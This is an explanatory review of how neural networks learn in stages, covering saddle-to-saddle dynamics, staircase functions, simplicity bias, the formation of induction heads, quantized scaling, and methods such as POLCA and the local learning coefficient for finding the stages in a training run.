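In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied the first step, in which training leaves the saddle point at zero, for a common type of deep network whose neurons output zero whenever their sum is negative. They proved that along the best escape direction, one component of each deeper layer's weight matrix dominates the others, and it dominates more the deeper the layer is. In layer 16 it is at least twice as strong as any other. They suggest that further saddle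 points follow. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving this for a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

### At most one new piece per stage

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) follows a whole training run, for a transformer simplified enough to make this possible. An attention head has four weight matrices. The product of two of them determines which positions the head takes information from, and the product of the other two determines what information it passes on. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so a matrix of rank zero does nothing.

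They proved that, if the starting weights are small enough, training proceeds in stages. In each stage, at most one head across all layers gains rank in one of its two products, by at most one. More generally, at most one new entry in the sparse weights grows from almost nothing to a noticeable size in each stage.

The proof compares how quickly different weights grow during a plateau. Near a saddle point, each small weight grows exponentially at a rate g set by the slope of the loss there, so a weight that starts at size α takes about ln(1/α)/g to become noticeable. Smaller starting weights move these times further apart, so even a modest difference in growth rate produces a clear order. For example, suppose the two fastest weights have rates 1 and 0.8. If both start at 10⁻⁶, the slower one has reached about 0.06 when the faster one reaches 1. If both start at 10⁻³⁰, the slower one has reached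 only 10⁻⁶ by then.

Once one component has outgrown the others, the network settles quickly at the next saddle point. The slopes are different there, so the remaining weights grow at new rates, but they keep the growth they have already made. What the network learns next therefore depends partly on earlier growth that was too small to affect its behaviour. Looking only at the loss, or at the components already in use, would miss this growth.

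The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The weight matrices are diagonal, so a head can rescale each input coordinate but not mix it with others.
- Only the attention weights train, and they start extremely close to zero.
- Training follows the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink.
- No two weights win the race at exactly the same time, and the active weights settle stably at each plateau.
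- The neurons' functions are smooth, and the best weights are finite, which some common losses do not guarantee.

The theorem limits each stage to at most one new piece, but it does not guarantee that earlier pieces remain. It allows an active weight to shrink back to almost nothing, although this never happened in the small test runs, which trained a single attention head on random data.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped the assumptions and trained all the layers of several image transformers and the language model GPT-2, using ordinary starting weights and the Adam optimiser. Ordinary starting matrices already have high rank, so the researchers measured the stable rank of the change in each head's two products since the start of training. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's directions divided by the square of the largest strength. The stable rank of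 the change rose gradually during training but remained low compared with that of the starting matrices. In an image transformer, smaller starting weights made this pattern more pronounced.

These measurements fit the theory, but they do not show that real transformers add one direction at a time. The average over many heads could also rise gradually if several directions grew together. The stable rank is also insensitive to weak directions. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, learning the second pattern raises it only from 1 to 1.11. And a new direction in a weight matrix need not correspond to a feature or circuit that a researcher would recognise.

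### When one piece makes the next one learnable

In the linear derivation, the network learns the strong pattern first, but it would learn the weak one on exactly the same schedule if the strong pattern were missing from the data. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) studies functions for which the order matters much more.

Their inputs are variables that each equal +1 or −1 at random. A small example of a staircase function is

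f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Each term is the previous one multiplied by one more variable. In the networks that they analysed, a neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs. Since the square of +1 or −1 is always 1, a neuron that adds x₁ and x₂ computes

(x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂

Squaring x₁ + x₂ gives a neuron the two-variable term x₁x₂, plus a constant that the network can subtract. A neuron in the next layer can add x₃ to this term and square again, which produces x₁x₂x₃. A single neuron can't compute x₁x₂x₃ directly from the inputs, because squaring x₁ + x₂ + x₃ gives products of only two variables. The network can therefore produce the three-variable term only after an earlier neuron computes a two-variable one.

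When the target is a staircase function, training builds x₁x₂ because it is one of the target's terms, and a neuron that computes it lowers the loss immediately. Each lower term of a staircase lowers the loss in this way before the network has learned the next one. If the target were x₁x₂x₃ alone, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ would not lower the loss at first. Knowing x₁x₂ does not help to predict x₁x₂x₃, since x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the gradient would not lead the network to learn x₁x₂ as an intermediate step.

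With only three variables, a network can find the isolated product reasonably efficiently, but this gets much harder as the number of variables grows. Abbe and his co-authors trained an ordinary five-layer network on inputs with 30 variables. It learned a staircase of ten terms almost perfectly, and the terms appeared in order of length. When the target was only the last term, the product of ten variables, the same network and settings learned essentially nothing. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten variables from 30, and no partial answer is better than a guess.

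The general condition is that, for every term with two or more variables, the function also contains the same term with exactly one variable removed. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can learn such functions efficiently, but only for their squaring networks and a special procedure that trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer. The experiment with ordinary training suggests that the principle also holds beyond the cases the proof covers. Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that gradient descent on ordinary networks can't learn a long staircase with its lower part cut off.

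The linear network and the staircase network both learn a simple piece and then a more complicated one, but the second piece depends on the first only in the staircase network. The order in which a network learns two pieces is therefore weak evidence that one depends on the other. A better test is to remove the simple piece from the data and see whether the network still learns the more complicated one.

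### Simple statistics first

Real data do not come with labelled patterns or terms, so researchers have looked for a looser version of the same order. Zhang and colleagues cite seven studies from 2017 to 2023, including one by Refinetti and colleagues, as evidence that networks often learn increasingly complex functions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) makes the claim about the statistics of the data. The tendency to learn simple solutions first, or to prefer them, is called simplicity bias.

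This pattern appears in the predictions of language models, which first reflect how often single tokens occur in the training text and later how often longer runs of tokens, called n-grams, occur. After "the United States of", a model using only the frequency of single tokens might predict a comma. One using pairs of tokens might predict "the", because it often follows "of". Predicting "America" takes a longer run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that Chang and colleagues found this progression in a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained from five random seeds in 2024. Going by its title, the 2025 study extends the finding to different architectures, training data and model sizes.

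This is good evidence about the order in which behaviour changes, but weaker evidence about mechanisms. The resemblance to n-gram statistics can also last well beyond the early phases. In 2024 work that the same study reviews, Nguyen chose a separate rule for each token, based on n-grams in the training text. The chosen rules matched a language model's top prediction up to 68–79% of the time. Because they were selected separately for each prediction, they describe what the model did but don't show that it used them.

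Biderman and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Saphra and Lopez that a language model's representations of syntax develop before those of meaning. None of the theorems above predicts this. "Simple" also has a different definition in each case: few hidden units in saddle-to-saddle theory, few variables in a staircase, and short runs of text in a language model. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces all of these orders of learning.

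A simple piece can also prevent a complicated one from forming. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the correct label perfectly. The trained networks still separated the classes perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than chance when the simple feature was scrambled. The result held for several types of network, on both synthetic and image-based data.

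The equations for the linear network suggest a likely reason. Growth is proportional to the remaining error, so once the simple feature has removed the error, almost nothing is left to make the complex features grow. The final weights show that the network ignores the complex features, and the order of learning would help to explain why.

### Where distinct stages disappear

The most important limit is that the plateaus depend on small starting values. In the table above, when both patterns start at 0.5, there is no plateau, and the network makes progress on both from the first step. Zhang and colleagues also found in simulations that larger random starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate sizes, the solutions still generally became more complex over time, but without clear breaks between them.

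Learning in stages depends on the network starting close to behaving like a narrower one, which does not strictly require small weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights arranged in only a few directions, and the networks learned in stages after an initial fast drop in the loss. When the initial weights already had as many directions as the task needed, the loss fell quickly without a plateau. The same architecture and data can therefore give a staged or a smooth loss curve, depending on the initial weights.

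Near-linear training, often called lazy training, is the opposite extreme. A very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights can fit its data while each weight hardly moves. Its output then changes almost linearly with the weights, and the similarity between training examples, which changed a lot in the two-weight network, stays nearly fixed. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* notes that in the limit of infinite width, this fixed similarity determines what a network tends to learn, and that in common architectures it strongly favours simple functions. So a network can learn simple functions faster than complex ones without learning them in separate stages.

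The type of neuron matters too. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks with tanh neurons start out like linear ones, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, but they probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Saxe and colleagues' tanh network followed the linear curves quite closely on its family-tree data. The two findings are compatible, because a close fit on one data set does not guarantee a close fit on others.

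Sometimes a network seems to improve one structure continuously instead of adding new ones. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained small transformers to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The ideal predictor tracks how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. He measured how accurately a simple linear readout could recover these probabilities from the transformer's activations. Over 10 million training steps, in 16 runs, the error soon began to fall smoothly, roughly as a power law, and the predictions improved in a similar way. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the error later rose and then began to level off. Describing this network as a list of added pieces would leave out most of what happened to the structure after it first appeared.

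A smooth overall loss curve can also hide separate learning events. If the linear network had a thousand patterns to learn, with slightly different strengths, it would learn them one after another, but the overall loss would show no plateaus. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which sudden improvements in particular skills were visible only when the loss was split by type of example, not in the average loss curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence against staged learning, though a plateau alone doesn't establish it either.

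Even when a network clearly learns in order, the pieces it learns early may not survive. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, each pattern rises to its final strength and stays there, but this follows from the assumption that the patterns never interact. When a language model's predictions stop following single-token frequencies and start following those of longer sequences, the model may have built on its earlier computation or replaced it, although Chang and Bergen did identify circuits for two-token statistics in the Pythia models in 2025.

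## How new circuits depend on earlier ones

A transformer can often continue a pattern that has appeared only once before in the same text. Given A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token, it predicts C because C followed B earlier. It does this with an induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers. The circuit is a good test case for the accretion hypothesis because neither head can do this alone, and because researchers have interfered with the circuit while it was forming.

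The linear and staircase networks showed that the order in which structures appear is weak evidence that one depends on another. To show that the earlier structure was necessary for the later one to form, researchers have to change the training run. Ablating the earlier structure after training tests only whether the finished network still uses it.

### What the two heads do

The previous-token head is in an earlier layer. At each position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position. In the sequence A B C A B, position 3 then holds both its own token, C, and the token before it, B.

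The induction head is in a later layer. Like any attention head, it compares a query from the current position with a key from each available position and attends most where the two match. At position 5, the query is the current token, B, and the keys are the copied previous tokens. Only position 3 has B as its previous token, so the induction head attends there. It then copies the token at position 3, C, towards the output, which raises the probability of C.

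Without the previous-token head, position 3 carries only C, with no record that B came before it. An induction head could attend to the earlier B at position 2, but copying from there would predict B again. If the model has a previous-token head but no induction head, position 3 does record the preceding B, but nothing uses that record to continue the pattern. The previous-token head may still help in other ways in ordinary text, because two tokens usually predict the next one better than one does.

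Olsson, Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't have memorised (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). The heads also seemed to affect predictions in ordinary prose. While induction heads were forming, models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of Harry Potter, because the name had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

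### How training can start a circuit whose parts are useless alone

Improving the previous-token head or the induction head lowers the loss only if the other head already exists. Unlike a staircase function, the induction circuit seems to have no lower step that helps by itself, which raises the question of how gradient descent begins to build it.

In an appendix labelled as speculation, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers three explanations for how a circuit's parts come to form. One, drawn from evolution, is that a part might form first because it is useful by itself, as a light-sensitive membrane would have been before there was a lens. But the researchers had already trained a two-layer transformer on a task where a previous-token head, which is one part of an induction circuit, was useless by itself. The tokens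 were random except for one stretch that appeared twice, so the previous token gave no information about the next one. The network still formed an induction circuit.

Another possibility is that the weights drift randomly until they partly form a circuit, which gradient descent then completes. Nanda and his co-authors doubted that this was enough to explain induction circuits, which are fairly complicated and take up only a small region of the possible weights.

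They preferred a third answer, based on the "lottery ticket" idea that an untrained network already contains rough versions of useful parts. In this view, weak fragments of many circuits overlap in the same weights. The gradients for useless fragments average out to zero, while those for useful fragments keep pushing in the same direction.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens is one such fragment. On A B C A B, it gives position 3 a record that is half A and half B. The records at positions 4 and 5 are one-third B and one-quarter B, and those at positions 1 and 2 contain no B. An induction head that searches these records for B will therefore attend slightly more to position 3, the correct position. Either sharper attention to the previous token or better matching would now lower the loss a little. Each improvement makes the other more valuable, just as each weight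 in the two-weight network sped up the growth of the other. For this reason, Nanda and colleagues expected circuits of this kind to form slowly at first and then suddenly.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) provide the best later test of this argument in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences that moved among ten states. Each sequence followed one of many tables giving the probability of moving from any state to any other. To predict a sequence from an unfamiliar table, a network has to estimate which states tend to follow the current one, based on the sequence so far. A statistical version of the induction head does this. When the training data contained enough different tables, the networks first predicted each state from how often it had appeared, continued to do so for a while, and then abruptly formed the induction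 circuit.

To find out what started the circuit, they derived a simplified network in which two numbers did most of the work. One, δ, is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state. The other, β, is how strongly the second layer matches the current state against the copied ones. A rough calculation suggests that only the product βδ affects the loss at first, which would make the starting point a saddle point. It would also leave unexplained why training goes towards positive values of both, since two negative numbers have the same product. A more careful calculation gives

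L ≈ L₀ − c_β β − c_δ δ

where L₀ is the loss on the plateau and both coefficients are small but positive. Each part therefore helps slightly without the other.

β helps for a reason much like the one in the A B C A B example. The first layer starts by averaging over the sequence, and the current state is slightly over-represented in the averages at positions whose state tends to follow it. δ helps because a sequence in data of this kind is slightly more likely than usual to return to the state it has just left, so attending to the previous state is a mildly useful way to guess the next one. This has little to do with induction, and the finished circuit doesn't use the guess. It is a small example of the evolutionary explanation, in which a part begins to grow because of a use it later loses.

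Gibson and colleagues then removed that early use by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which destroyed the tendency to return but kept the longer-range patterns. As their theory predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, while δ now grew with the square of time, because δ became useful only as β grew. The induction circuit still formed, so an independent use for the previous-token step helps the circuit start forming earlier but is not essential. This agrees with what Nanda and his co-authors saw with random tokens.

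These results support the main idea of the lottery-ticket answer, that crude versions of both parts work together well enough for training to improve them. But regularities in the data and plain averaging started the process in every run, so the networks didn't need lucky starting weights or a rare fluctuation. The calculation is for very simple data, and natural text may give each part many more small uses.

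### Building the previous-token step into the network

The first evidence that induction heads matter in language models came from when they form during training. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from having more preceding text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this benefit rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. Models with a single layer formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

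Other explanations for this coincidence in time remain possible, especially for the larger models, which had only 15 checkpoints each. Olsson and her co-authors suggested that this may be when a network learns to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms that help with in-context learning.

Their next experiment changed the architecture so that the network no longer had to learn the previous-token step. In the "smeared key" design, each head's key at position j becomes a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

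new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The network learns a value of α for each head, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at position 3 can now include information about the first B directly, so a single head at the second B can find the token that followed the first. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and in deeper models in-context learning improved earlier than usual.

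The one-layer result is the more informative of the two. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, so its new ability can't have come from learning to combine attention layers. It had lacked information about the previous token in its keys. The earlier transition in deeper models suggests that they usually spend part of the plateau learning to supply this information. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in the finished model could not have shown this, because ablation reveals only what the model needs at that checkpoint.

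Ablation gives evidence about whether a model keeps using its induction heads. In small attention-only models, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their full-scale models. They were also more confident that induction heads explain most in-context learning at the transition than at the end of training, since other mechanisms could take over later without changing the in-context learning score.

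### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the circuit in more detail. They gave small two-layer transformers two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise each character's label. It had to find the matching image and copy its label. The networks first learned to pick one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose quite suddenly to 99.99%.

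The researchers set chosen activations to their correct values from the first step of training, which they call clamping, and let the network learn everything else. They kept only one head in the second layer for these runs. If learning the clamped part had been delaying the rest, the loss should fall sooner or more smoothly.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
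| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token, matching, copying the label | Much the same shape |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching, copying the label | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
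| Previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential, no plateau |

Researchers concluded that the sudden drop in loss comes mainly from three subcircuits that develop together: the previous-token step, the matching step, and the step that copies the label to the output. Supplying the copying step shortened the drop even more than supplying the previous-token step did, although earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy.

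Singh and his co-authors explained this with a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities, a, b and c. A version with single numbers shows the effect. Suppose that the product abc should reach 1, each number starts at 0.1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The rate at which a grows is

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

This rate is about 0.01 at the start. When all three must be learned, the product reaches one half after 9.1 units of time. If c is already 1, it takes 2.3 units, and if both b and c are 1, it takes 0.6 units and there is no plateau. A part that could be learned quickly can therefore make little progress for most of its training time because the others are not yet in place.

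In these networks, the parts of the induction circuit mostly grew together, each limited by the weakness of the others, rather than the previous-token head forming first and the induction head building on it. This makes the circuit a less tidy example of accretion than it may seem. The whole circuit may be the smallest piece that is useful to treat as a single addition, at least when its parts have no separate uses.

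The full networks had eight heads in the second layer, and all of them developed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of them from the finished network made almost no difference, except for the strongest. Accuracy was about 98% without the strongest head, and also about 98% with that head alone. The heads' contributions add up, and the weaker ones together can replace the strongest. The previous-token step was also redundant, because three first-layer heads could each supply at least one of the strong induction heads. Because of this redundancy, ablating heads one at a time would not have revealed most of the circuit.

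The extra heads did affect how fast the networks learned. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head active, each of the eight could learn the task, but the transition came later. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network, but the order of the others changed. One was among the slowest when trained alone but emerged second in the full network, possibly because the presence of the strongest head helped it. As in the simplified attention model, the starting weights may influence which head emerges first.

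Barez and colleagues cite this work as showing that a sharp transition can come from the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually, but this is only part of the explanation. The transition remained sharp with a single induction head, so most of the suddenness must come from the parts within one circuit. Singh's group saw smooth learning in a subcircuit only after supplying the other subcircuits.

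A component can also stay in use while its role changes. Early in training, the first-layer heads in these networks helped to predict the label directly. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but the induction heads still depended on them.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

If the parts of a circuit limit one another, a change to the data that slows one part should delay the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues found that adding more classes of characters made the matching slower to learn but left the copying almost unaffected, while adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the full circuit. Each subcircuit learns much faster when the others are supplied, so Singh and colleagues suggested using short training runs of this kind to anticipate how a change in the data would affect a full run.

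In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of weights, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, the number of tokens in the input.

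The theory of Gibson and colleagues predicts a much weaker effect of sequence length, N. If the network learns only from its prediction at the end of each sequence, the time should grow as N/log N. If it learns from its predictions at every position, as language models do, the time should grow roughly as N/(log N)². Going from 512 to 1,024 tokens would multiply the time by about 1.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, compared with four under the quadratic law.

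The two studies used different tasks and different simplified networks, so each may be right about its own case. Gibson's group confirmed their prediction for learning from the last position, both in their simplified network and in a more standard two-layer transformer without its first feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately). But they note that more sophisticated optimisers and other ways of encoding token positions have effects that the theory doesn't capture. The formulas describe how waiting time changes with length in small networks, but they don't yet predict the training step at which a particular language model will form induction heads.

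### Structures that appear before an ability

The induction circuit is unusually easy to analyze because researchers know what each part should do. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a less clearly defined case in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words. When the model has to predict "nests" in "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

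In three runs with different random seeds, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved sharply soon after the attention pattern had levelled off. This connection would have been hard to see in the finished models, because the strength of their syntactic attention did not correlate with their abilities across random seeds.

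To test whether the ability depended on the attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words:

L = L_task + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the largest attention weight between two related words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the sharp improvement in grammar did not appear within the 300,000 steps analysed. Barez and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, but Chen's paper reports that suppression prevented the ability from emerging. A negative λ, which rewards syntactic attention, made the loss improve sooner but the final model worse. In those runs, the grammatical ability appeared before the attention pattern had finished growing, so the ability may need only a certain amount of that pattern.

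This is good evidence that the ability needs syntactic attention, but it doesn't show whether the model needs that attention to learn grammar or to use it, because a permanent penalty restricts both. A model that had to keep ignoring related words might fail a grammar test even if it could have learned the rules some other way. Suppressing the attention only after the ability had formed would help to separate the two explanations, because the model should no longer need a structure that it used only for learning.

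Something similar seems to happen when language models learn facts. According to Barez and colleagues, *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet et al., 2025) reports that the attention-based circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau in factual learning, which is followed by rapid improvement. So a model can be building the circuits it needs before its measured knowledge of facts improves.

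This order is weaker evidence of dependence than the BERT experiment, since a third change could have caused both the circuits and the later improvement. Barez and colleagues also review a 2025 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which several kinds of attention head, including induction heads and heads with syntactic patterns, acquired their functions in the same stretch of training. When so much changes at once, many pairs of structures will appear by coincidence in an order that suggests dependence. To show that recall circuits are necessary for learning facts, researchers would have to block or supply them during training.

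### When an earlier solution gets in the way

Chen's group also applied the penalty for short periods at the beginning of training. Suppressing syntactic attention for the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than ordinary training, even after both had learned grammar, though the advantage faded in longer runs. They attribute the advantage to competition between syntactic attention and another useful strategy, which normally develops less well because syntactic attention takes over. Under suppression, this other strategy appeared at about 6,000 steps. Continuing the suppression beyond that point damaged performance and blocked syntactic attention for a long time afterwards.

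Simpler solutions can delay induction circuits too. In 2024, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* described transformers that at first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols in the sequence, and finally switched to the frequencies of pairs. The study found evidence that the single-symbol solution delayed the pair solution, so the intermediate stage was not simply a foundation for the final circuit, even though it always came first.

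In the experiments by Gibson and colleagues, competition could stop the circuit from forming at all. With fewer than about 94 different tables of probabilities in the training data, the networks memorised the tables instead of forming an induction head. They explained this with a model in which the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of what two circuits predict:

prediction = θ × (circuit 1) + (1 − θ) × (circuit 2)

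Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better. A circuit's weight also scales its gradient, so the circuit that falls behind learns more slowly. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

They tested this by changing how fast each of the two competing mechanisms developed. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention roughly doubled the number of tables the network needed before it would form an induction head. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network a label for the table each sequence came from, raised that number about tenfold. The first experiment changed only the learning speed, so the network could still represent an induction circuit. In the additional cases where the circuit failed to form, it failed because memorisation had developed faster.

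## Finding the stages in a training run

Researchers could study the induction circuit closely because they already knew what it does and roughly when it forms. They don't know either of these things about most of what a network learns. To explain a network by the changes that built it, they need a way to find those changes, and the overall loss curve shows very few of them.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

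Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a small algorithm, which the network either has or lacks. They called these pieces quanta. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first. They also assumed that the kth most useful quantum helps on a fraction of examples

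pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If every quantum lowers the loss equally on the examples that need it, the loss still to be removed after n quanta depends on how often the remaining ones come up. Adding up their frequencies gives a total proportional to n^−α. This is a smooth power law, like the ones researchers see when they train larger models or train for longer.

Suppose that α is 0.4 and rarer quanta take proportionally longer to learn. The tenth quantum is then 25 times rarer than the first and takes 25 times as long to learn. Halving the remaining loss takes about 5.7 times as many quanta and 11 times as many training steps. Each quantum still brings a sudden gain on the examples that need it, but the hundredth lowers the average loss only about 1/630 as much as the first.

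Michaud and his co-authors tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input had 100 random bits and a code for one subtask, which asked whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law with α = 0.4. In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

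In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) found that, across 64 similar tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the typical fall on a single task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier. In another experiment, some tasks built on simpler ones. When the dependent tasks appeared only slightly more often than the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the dependent tasks appeared five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently by a direct shortcut. A network can therefore learn the same set of functions in different orders, depending on how often each is needed in the training data.

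The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud's group followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding layers. Loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but loss on most fell across several sizes. They suggested that most tokens depend on many quanta. That may be right, but a single skill that improves gradually would produce the same smooth curve, so these curves can't show that knowledge of language comes in discrete pieces.

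According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model also usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, though it predicts quite accurately how the loss falls with model size. The paper's "domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time, fits published results on training steps somewhat better, though the paper does not claim that it fully describes them.

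### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Researchers can draw a separate loss curve for each task only if they know what the tasks are. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It extends loss change allocation, which divides the fall in loss among individual weights. POLCA instead divides each example's loss among directions in the space of weights, and a single direction can involve every weight.

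To choose the directions, the researchers go through the checkpoints in order. At each one, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out those they already have. They drop directions along which the average loss rises over training, since movement there is mostly oscillation. For an example x, a direction b and a short interval of training, they then calculate

change in x's loss due to b ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance moved along b) + curvature correction

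Adding up these changes gives each example a separate loss curve for every direction. A clustering program groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. Because the program clusters each direction separately, one example can belong to several groups, which makes sense if a prediction depends on several skills.

Kangaslahti and her co-authors first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but only POLCA isolated carrying.

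| What the clustering used | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a sudden change after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation by weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

The average loss had levelled off by about step 1,000, so it would have hidden the changes counted in the last column. The other column reports only the best cluster, which favours a method that produces many clusters. But one of POLCA's first two directions already gave a cluster in which 90% of the examples were carries, so its result is unlikely to be luck.

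The researchers kept 26 directions in a 40-million-parameter transformer trained on English Wikipedia. For 22 of these directions, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several clusters changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same examples fell smoothly.

If an example's total loss is smooth, something else must offset any sudden drop along one direction. Any smooth curve can be written as a step plus a remainder, so the choice of directions could create a jump that has no special meaning. The arithmetic result is the best evidence against this worry, because carrying is a real skill that the researchers defined independently of the directions. For the English data, they wrote the descriptions after seeing the clusters, which makes the match less convincing.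 Kangaslahti and her co-authors consider the best choice of directions an open question. They also note that the method is hard to apply to large models because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations.

### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures how much one can vary the weights around a checkpoint without raising the loss. In the two-weight network, the best solutions are all the pairs whose product is 1. Training stopped close to (1, 1), but one can move the weights along the curve from (1, 1) to (2, ½) without raising the loss. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models like this, in which many different weights compute the same function. Classical statistics assumes that the loss near its minimum is bowl-shaped in every direction, which is not true of neural networks.

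Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, used this theory to define the complexity of one particular solution w*, a local minimum of the loss. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the loss at w*, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant, and m is a whole number. In the simplest cases, m is 1 and the logarithm disappears.

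Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss stays within ε of zero when w is between −ε^½ and ε^½, an interval of length 2ε^½. The LLC, λ, is the exponent of ε in this length, so here it is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^¼ and the LLC is ¼.

| Tolerance ε | Low-loss stretch for w² | Low-loss stretch for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
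| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

With w⁴, good weights become scarce more slowly as the tolerance shrinks, so specifying a good solution takes less precision. Each halving of the tolerance requires about λ extra bits, where λ is the LLC, so a solution with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that it takes fewer bits to specify.

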